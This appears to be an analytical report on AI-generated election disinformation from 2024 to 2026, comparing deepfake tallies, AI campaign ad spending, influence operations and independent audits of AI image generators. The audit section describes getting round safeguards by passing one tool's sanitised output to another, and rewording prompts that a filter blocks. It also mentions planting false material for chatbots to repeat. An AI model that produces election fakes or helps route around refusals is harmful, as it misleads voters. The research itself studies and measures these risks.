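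One group's count for a single country is higher than another's for 50 countries, mainly because the groups counted different things. These numbers therefore don't measure how common AI fakes were.

| Total | Source | Place and period | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | CETaS | UK, France and EU, June–July 2024 | A confirmed viral case |
| 78 | WIRED | Worldwide, 2024 | A known use of AI in political content, deceptive or not |
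| 133 | German Marshall Fund | Several countries, from September 2023 | An AI-made item about an election |
| 215 | International Panel on the Information Environment | 50 countries, 2024 | An incident involving generative AI in an election |
| 231 | Postiglione and colleagues | US, May–December 2024 | A deepfake on social media that shows or refers to a political figure |

Adding the lists' totals together would count the best-known fakes several times. Any list covering the US in the summer of 2024 should contain the Harris parody, for example. The fake Biden call to New Hampshire voters fits the subject and dates of the three middle lists, but it came in January, too early for the list by Postiglione and colleagues, and CETaS's list of 27 covers only European elections.

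Postiglione and colleagues collected 414 items from an academic database of political deepfakes, from fact-checkers and from Google Alerts for the word "deepfake". They then removed 106 that were outside their date range, 59 that were no longer online, 16 that came from ordinary websites and 2 from platforms with too few entries. Dropping the items that were no longer online was reasonable, since the team wanted to measure likes and views. But platforms delete some posts because they are harmful, so the worst fakes may be the most likely to be missing.

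Of the 231 deepfakes, 149 date from six days in August 2024, and on most days the team recorded none. The team connects the August cluster to the Democratic National Convention and suggests that people post deepfakes in anticipation of big political events. Another possible explanation is that on 13 August Musk's company xAI released an image generator on X that readily drew politicians. Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Had Little Impact on 2024 Elections Because They Aren't Very Good* reports that mentions of deepfakes in X's Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts, mostly accompanied the release of new image tools. The team acknowledged that its correlations do not establish causes. Its data also contain no deepfake aimed at a single party in the week before polling day, which is more likely a gap in the collection than a lull.

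The same dataset shows that the number of deepfakes is a poor guide to their audience. In the week before the convention, when deepfakes were most numerous, they averaged 22,809 likes each, compared with 60,978 for those posted at other times. Daily views peaked at 79.9 million on 21 July, a day with fewer than ten deepfakes.

Even within one country, counts vary with the definition used. Gizmodo reports that the News Literacy Project collected more than 1,000 pieces of misinformation about the US presidential election and linked 6% of them, or roughly 60, to AI. Postiglione and colleagues found about four times as many, partly because they included any deepfake of a political figure, whether or not it misled anyone about the election. All the lists concentrate on recognisable items of media, so most would miss the articles that Iranian operators placed in real news outlets.

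### Scams, turnout and chatbots in 2025

By late 2025 CETaS was paying less attention to viral smears. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, examined financial scams that exploited elections, attempts to reduce turnout, and disinformation sophisticated enough to make debunking harder. He also warned that some political parties and people who "poison" chatbots, by planting false material for them to pick up and repeat, were making the problem worse.

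Including scams broadens the definition of election harm, because scammers want money rather than votes. But a pensioner who loses savings to a scam impersonating the prime minister has suffered a more certain harm than a voter who scrolls past a smear, and may trust the prime minister less afterwards.

Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 saw a clear attempt to suppress turnout. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, describes a deepfake in which the candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw, announce that the election was off and urge her supporters not to vote. Vijay Rangarajan, who runs the UK's Electoral Commission, said that a similar fake in Britain would "move a significant amount of votes". He may be right, but the Irish case does not establish it, because Connolly won and could have done so whether or not the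 deepfake lost her votes. The same trick would be much more dangerous in a council race that is decided by a few dozen votes and that national newsrooms don't cover.

By 2025, parties were using AI openly. Democracy Reporting International, a group that monitors elections, found AI-generated content in about 7% of Facebook and Instagram posts from accounts of the far-right AfD during Germany's election that year. In the Dutch election that October, AI content was fairly rare, but according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), some deepfake posts drew 23 times the engagement of standard political content. That figure describes the most successful posts rather than typical ones, and engagement includes comments from people who disliked them.

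### The 2026 midterms

The reassuring verdict on 2024 rested partly on AI content being scarce, which was no longer true by 2026. *What's the harm?* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything the charity examined. That is well above the 6% of 2024, though it doesn't measure political AI content, because Full Fact chooses what to check and covers much more than elections.

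The change was most visible in American campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political ads, had identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the project's tally had reached 220 by mid-October. The spending of at least $137 million compares with about $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Nine days after the 3 November vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited the higher total from Poynter and noted that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

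These totals cover the cost of showing the ads, not of making them, and they count an ad even if AI made only part of it. Spending on all political advertising had passed $7 billion by 29 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI ads accounted for less than 3% of the money.

The true share is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its researchers found AI ads by following news coverage, searching for disclaimers and looking for AI visuals. They could spot obvious cases, such as an ad in the Maine governor's race that shows Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash. But Michael Franz, the project's co-director, acknowledged that they miss less obvious uses. Disclaimers are of limited help,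 since more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried none, according to a report cited in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Still, better detection cannot plausibly explain a rise of more than 3,000-fold.

The rise is also evidence about whether deepfakes were rare in 2024 because they offered little advantage or because people feared the consequences. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study which found that campaigns avoided generative AI because they expected the press and public to react badly, and it sees signs that this reluctance is fading. Cheap fakes, which are made without AI, cost no more to produce in 2026 than before, yet campaigns turned to AI. This supports the explanation Daepp and colleagues gave, that people had feared the consequences, although the tools had also improved.

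PolitiFact cites the Senate race in Texas, where AI-made clips showed the Democrat James Talarico reading out his own posts on X. A researcher would struggle to code these clips as deceptive or not, because the posts were real but the footage of him reading them was fake. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools also repeated falsehoods from another video about Talarico that was probably AI-made. This is close to the danger CETaS had described a year earlier, whether or not anyone intended it. A voter who asks an AI tool about a candidate may receive the false claim without seeing the video, and so miss signs of fakery such as strange lighting or stiff lips.

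Foreign operators were also active, including in a campaign of celebrity deepfakes attributed to Russia. But the largest known spending came from domestic groups that bought airtime openly. They didn't need to hide who they were or manipulate an algorithm to get their material shown, so they were not stopped by the price of an audience, the obstacle that Simon and his co-authors emphasise. Because they acted openly, most of this activity also falls outside company threat reports, which focus on covert misuse.

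The $187 million shows that campaigns thought AI ads were worth running, but not that the ads worked. Campaigns have long spent heavily on conventional ads that barely move voters in experiments. An AI-made ad could do better, do the same, or put people off. To find out, researchers would have to show an AI version of a message to one group of voters and a conventional version to a similar group, then compare their responses.

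## Whether outside investigations bear out company reports

Graphika, a firm that sells intelligence about online manipulation, largely agrees with the companies that AI propaganda has found few real readers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine pro-Russian, pro-Chinese and pro-Indian operations in the firm's report *Cheap Tricks*. AI had let the operators produce more material faster, but most of it was poor, with broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures that still carried an AI tool's watermark. Judging by publicly visible engagement, little of it reached people outside the operations' own networks. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that researchers' early expectations of sophisticated AI propaganda had been largely overstated.

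A network that Graphika named Falsos Amigos is typical. Its operators, very likely in China, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to publish AI-written summaries and translations of articles from the state broadcaster CGTN. They left CGTN's logo on some of the thumbnails. The code of one site contained a request, apparently to OpenAI's image generator, for a "vibrant and sleek logo design".

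Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe their cases as representative of documented operations, but a campaign with fluent English and no leftover prompts is less likely to be documented. The finding that AI propaganda is sloppy therefore partly reflects which operators get caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described a Chinese operator that had used ChatGPT to write long anti-American articles in Spanish, which mainstream Latin American outlets published. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, published nine months later, does not discuss that case.

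### Did anyone see it?

Shadow Play, one of the nine operations Graphika examined, was a network of at least 30 YouTube channels whose videos mostly argued that China was outdoing the United States in technology and trade. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which exposed it in 2023, counted more than 4,500 videos. The channels gained 120 million views, or roughly 27,000 per video, and 730,000 subscribers. Graphika still judged that the videos had failed to gain organic engagement, because some had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

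Tens of thousands of views with no comments suggest that an operator bought the views, but they don't prove it, because most people who watch a video don't comment on it. Outside investigators can't settle the question without YouTube's records, which they don't have.

Two outside investigators seem to disagree about the reach of CopyCop, the Russian operation that left chatbot prompts in its articles. CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them imitating news outlets. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that its posts drew minimal engagement, but also that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, said the operation had very high visibility. Both findings could be right if other people spread the stories.

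DC Weekly, a similar site, worked in the same way. It posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied the site. Most of the researchers worked at Clemson University, whose Media Forensics Hub had helped the BBC expose it in December 2023. DC Weekly filled its pages with other outlets' news to look genuine, and slipped in more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One was that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. Counting likes on the site's routine articles would have missed nearly all of this activity.

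Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that cloned the websites of real newspapers, is another partial exception. Graphika concluded that it failed to attract significant engagement before US authorities detected it. A week before the US election, Lesser's *Foreign Malign Election Meddling Persists but Struggles to Gain Traction* (2024) took a similar view of foreign operations. But DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024) found an Instagram account, PrideWave, some of whose posts had more than 500,000 views and thousands of likes. The account used memes to draw followers to a Doppelganger site that posed as an LGBTQ+ outlet while running headlines about "LGBTQIA+ propaganda". A companion account aimed at Jewish Americans drew far less engagement, probably because it did not rely on memes. DFRLab did not establish that AI had made the memes, so PrideWave's reach is not evidence that AI helped the operation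 find an audience.

By 2026 Graphika itself was finding AI content that real people watched. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) identified over 300 accounts and channels on which AI personas, or deepfakes of real commentators such as Rachel Maddow, discussed world affairs. Viewers subscribed and asked questions in the comments, even though YouTube labelled most of the videos as AI-made or altered. Much of the commentary was factual, and anti-Western and pro-Chinese themes recurred. Graphika could not identify the operators or show that they were working together, and it thought some of them might only want advertising money. The case weakens the assumption that audiences ignore cheaply made AI video, but it may not be an influence operation.

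OpenAI's high ratings from October 2026 need checking as well as its low ones. The company put the Iranian operators' nearly 100 articles by invented journalists in Category Four of the Breakout Scale, which is meant for uncritical coverage in the mainstream media. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds details that anyone can verify. The British site Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. But the pieces on the American site Daily Kos appeared in its community section, where anyone can post without staff review, so they do not meet the Category Four standard. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

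The high rating for the Russian operation is easier to defend. According to Johnson, during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, its operators released a fake recording in which a state water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, which shows that the story had reached officials who felt they had to answer it, but not how many people believed the recording.

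The companies are mostly right that operations' own accounts attract little attention. Their estimates of reach are probably too low when influencers or politicians repeat a story without naming its source, and may be too high when a company counts placements without checking how selective the outlet was or how many people read the article.

### Checking Sneer Review

Outside investigators can sometimes check a company's finding against public posts. In June 2025, OpenAI exposed Sneer Review, an operation likely originating in China that used ChatGPT to write short posts in English, Chinese and Urdu, and comments on those posts. Such comments make an account with no real audience look popular.

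Sadek and Fulde-Hardy then looked for the same tactic on X and found accounts using it for an incoherent mix of causes. Some supported China and others attacked it. Posts also favoured Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's ruling party, the BJP. The campaigns repeated every week, sometimes with identical comments. A government would be unlikely to pay for propaganda against itself, so Graphika inferred that a commercial operator was probably serving several clients at once. The accounts gained no traction beyond artificial amplification.

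Graphika's check supports OpenAI's account of the method but suggests a different explanation of who was behind it. The two explanations are compatible, since a contractor can be based in China and sell to anyone. However, Graphika matched a pattern of behaviour and could not see the ChatGPT accounts, so some of what it found may belong to a different operator using the same method.

If Graphika is right, counting operations by the cause they promote would exaggerate the number of organisations involved. The same contractor's work could appear in one company's report as a pro-Chinese campaign and in another's as a pro-Indian one. OpenAI thought the Iranian operation it reported also looked like the work of a firm for hire.

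### What AI added

Most company reports describe an operation after it has adopted AI, so readers cannot tell what changed. Wack and colleagues could compare DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI because the site switched methods almost overnight. Until 20 September 2023 it copied articles word for word, mainly from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. After that date it used a language model to rewrite the articles it took. One of the first carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

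The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After switching to AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had before a two-month slowdown that preceded the switch. Comparing against the slowdown would have made the increase look larger. The operators had previously needed articles that already had the right slant, but with AI they could take a neutral report, or translate a Russian one, and have the model add the cynicism. Leaked notes show that they also used AI to score stories for importance.

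In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles as persuasive as the earlier ones, which were copied from human writers. Using the model also increased the volume of articles and removed an important clue, since searching for a sentence from the new articles no longer led to the original. This bears out the 2023 forecast by Goldstein and colleagues that AI would make campaigns harder to discover through copied text.

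The study covers a single site and has no comparison site that did not adopt AI. The researchers acknowledged that the operators might have made other changes at the same time. Even so, the study is better evidence of AI's contribution than a company's description of what its users typed.

OpenAI's account of AI's contribution has changed. In May 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with distribution, which he considered the main challenge. By October 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* (2026), the company said AI had helped operators place content before wider audiences. Darren Linvill, a co-author of the DC Weekly study, credited AI with making the Iranian articles publishable and told NPR that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. Better writing can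 solve part of the distribution problem because an article that an editor accepts reaches the outlet's readers.

Linvill's comment is an expert's judgement, and nobody has tested it by sending the same editors pitches written without AI and counting how many they accept. He saw less benefit from AI in the Russian operation. He said its staff had used ChatGPT as a shortcut, much as other people do, and that this had helped get them caught.

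Company case studies therefore probably overstate AI's added value, because they describe in detail the tasks that ChatGPT or Claude performed but include the human work only where users mentioned it. The year-end summaries are more likely to understate it. Meta called the gains in 2024 "only incremental", which fits poorly with the Clemson team's finding that a site more than doubled its output, although the team was judging only one network and Meta was judging many.

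### Operations that nobody counts

Company reports almost certainly undercount influence operations. OpenAI exposed the Russian operation Stop News in October 2024, and OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that it was back a year later and trying to make videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI learned of this because the operators also used ChatGPT. If they had used only a privately run open-weight model, no developer would have had records. Outside investigators could still have found the videos, but would have struggled to work out which model made them.

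Even a developer's own records can be ambiguous. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the activity it examines falls into a "gray zone". A request to translate a text or build a website looks the same from a propagandist as from a small business.

Some operators also hide from outside investigators. DFRLab's *The Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* (2024) explains that Doppelganger's links often took American users to a fake news site but showed everyone else a blank page. A researcher who clicked on one from Berlin would have seen only the blank page.

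Governments can sometimes obtain evidence that other investigators can't. In September 2024 the US Justice Department published an affidavit on Doppelganger that drew on internal planning documents from the Russian firm behind it. Packet Storm reported that the affidavit identified five OpenAI accounts that the operation had used to write and edit articles and comments. This supported OpenAI's statement four months earlier that Doppelganger was using ChatGPT, though the government's evidence may have come partly from OpenAI.

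The most worrying possibility comes from leaked documents in which GoLaxy, a Chinese company, claims to use AI to collect data about people, profile them and write messages tailored to each profile, all on a large scale. Pamir Consulting, a firm that studies China, alleges that GoLaxy has links to the Chinese military. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy took the documents as a sign of ambition but had seen no compelling evidence that such a campaign was in operation.

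GoLaxy may have exaggerated to impress customers, as the Russian operators did when they took credit for events they had not caused. Research on persuasion also gives some reason to doubt that tailoring messages makes them much more persuasive. But the absence of a visible campaign is weaker evidence here than it would be for mass-produced video, because a system that sends different, plausible messages to different people would avoid the repeated captions and shared templates that investigators look for.

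Company reports can also make the threat look more widespread than it is by counting a contractor's clients as separate operations, or by treating people who want advertising money as propagandists. They can also report the same operation repeatedly. Alliance4Europe's *Fool Me Once* found Doppelganger still active on X and Facebook after civil society groups and the European Commission had warned both companies about its methods. An operation listed as taken down may therefore still be running. These overcounts are probably smaller than the amount of activity that goes undetected, but nobody knows how large that amount is.

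### Refusals and audits

OpenAI and Meta reported how many requests for images of politicians they had refused before the 2024 US election, but not how many they had accepted. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, measured refusal rates independently. Each week from August to November 2024, the Princeton team sent the same 400 prompts, based on news headlines about eight politicians, to three image generators.

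| Generator | Share of prompts blocked | What else the team found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17% | Removed politicians' names from nearly all the prompts it accepted |
| Stability AI | 15% | Blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election, then about 64% |
| StarryAI | 0% | Did not rewrite prompts either |

If ChatGPT had refused requests at the 17% rate the team measured for OpenAI, it would have accepted about 1.2 million requests alongside the 250,000 it refused. Most of the accepted requests would have produced a picture of an unnamed politician, so OpenAI's protection was better than its refusal rate suggests. Many of the prompts were also harmless, such as one for a photograph of Tim Walz on the campaign trail, and a good safeguard need not block them. OpenAI's refusals were also inconsistent, which is harder to excuse. When it blocked one wording of a prompt, it blocked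 a second wording with the same meaning only about a quarter of the time.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, asked chatbots for clearly deceptive material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false claims about election fraud. Their answers were less reliable in the details. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Lawrence Norden, one of the study's authors.

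Every tool the Brennan Center asked for fake images, audio or video produced convincing fakes. When the team repeated the image tests in October 2026, ChatGPT had improved and was producing cartoons instead. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

Refusal counts tend to overstate protection, as one of the tests shows. The researchers asked Runway, a video and image tool, for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, and Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They then gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. Runway could count this as a success for its safeguards, even though the user ended up with the fake. The tests show what a determined person can make, not how many propagandists have done so or whether anyone believed the results.

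### How independent are the outsiders?

AI developers benefit if they appear vigilant and if the misuse they find turns out to be harmless, so they have an interest in reporting that they caught many operations and that none had much effect. OpenAI's October 2026 report is more credible in this respect, because the company acknowledged that two operations using ChatGPT had reached a wider public.

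Graphika sells protection from influence operations, so it benefits if customers are worried. It tells potential customers that it has briefed more than 60 government agencies and that NATO and the European Parliament use its work. Its conclusion that most AI propaganda fails goes against that commercial interest, which makes it more believable than a frightening conclusion would have been.

Graphika's agreement with the companies is not fully independent confirmation, because they rely on some of the same evidence. Graphika learned of Sneer Review from OpenAI and relied on Meta's attribution of the Chinese operation Spamouflage to people linked to Chinese law enforcement. Its report *Cheap Tricks* also cites the 2024 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as evidence that the threat may have been overstated.

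DFRLab also depends on company data. It took PrideWave's view counts from a research tool that Meta provides. DFRLab's *FIMI 101* (2024) reports that its investigators found more than 2,300 Facebook and Instagram assets in Doppelganger's European campaign, but that the estimate of the operation's ad spending, $105,000, came from Meta.

The Clemson and Princeton teams relied least on what companies chose to disclose. The Clemson team downloaded a propaganda site's complete archive, and the Princeton team sent its own prompts. Their results were also the least consistent with the companies' reassurances, which is a reason to want more research like theirs.

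One source of outside checks has shrunk in the United States. Norden told Hendrix that the federal government had stopped supporting a centre through which election officials, private companies and national security officials shared information about threats. Many of the officials who ran such work have left or lost their jobs. Norden also said some election officials would now refuse federal help because they no longer trust it.
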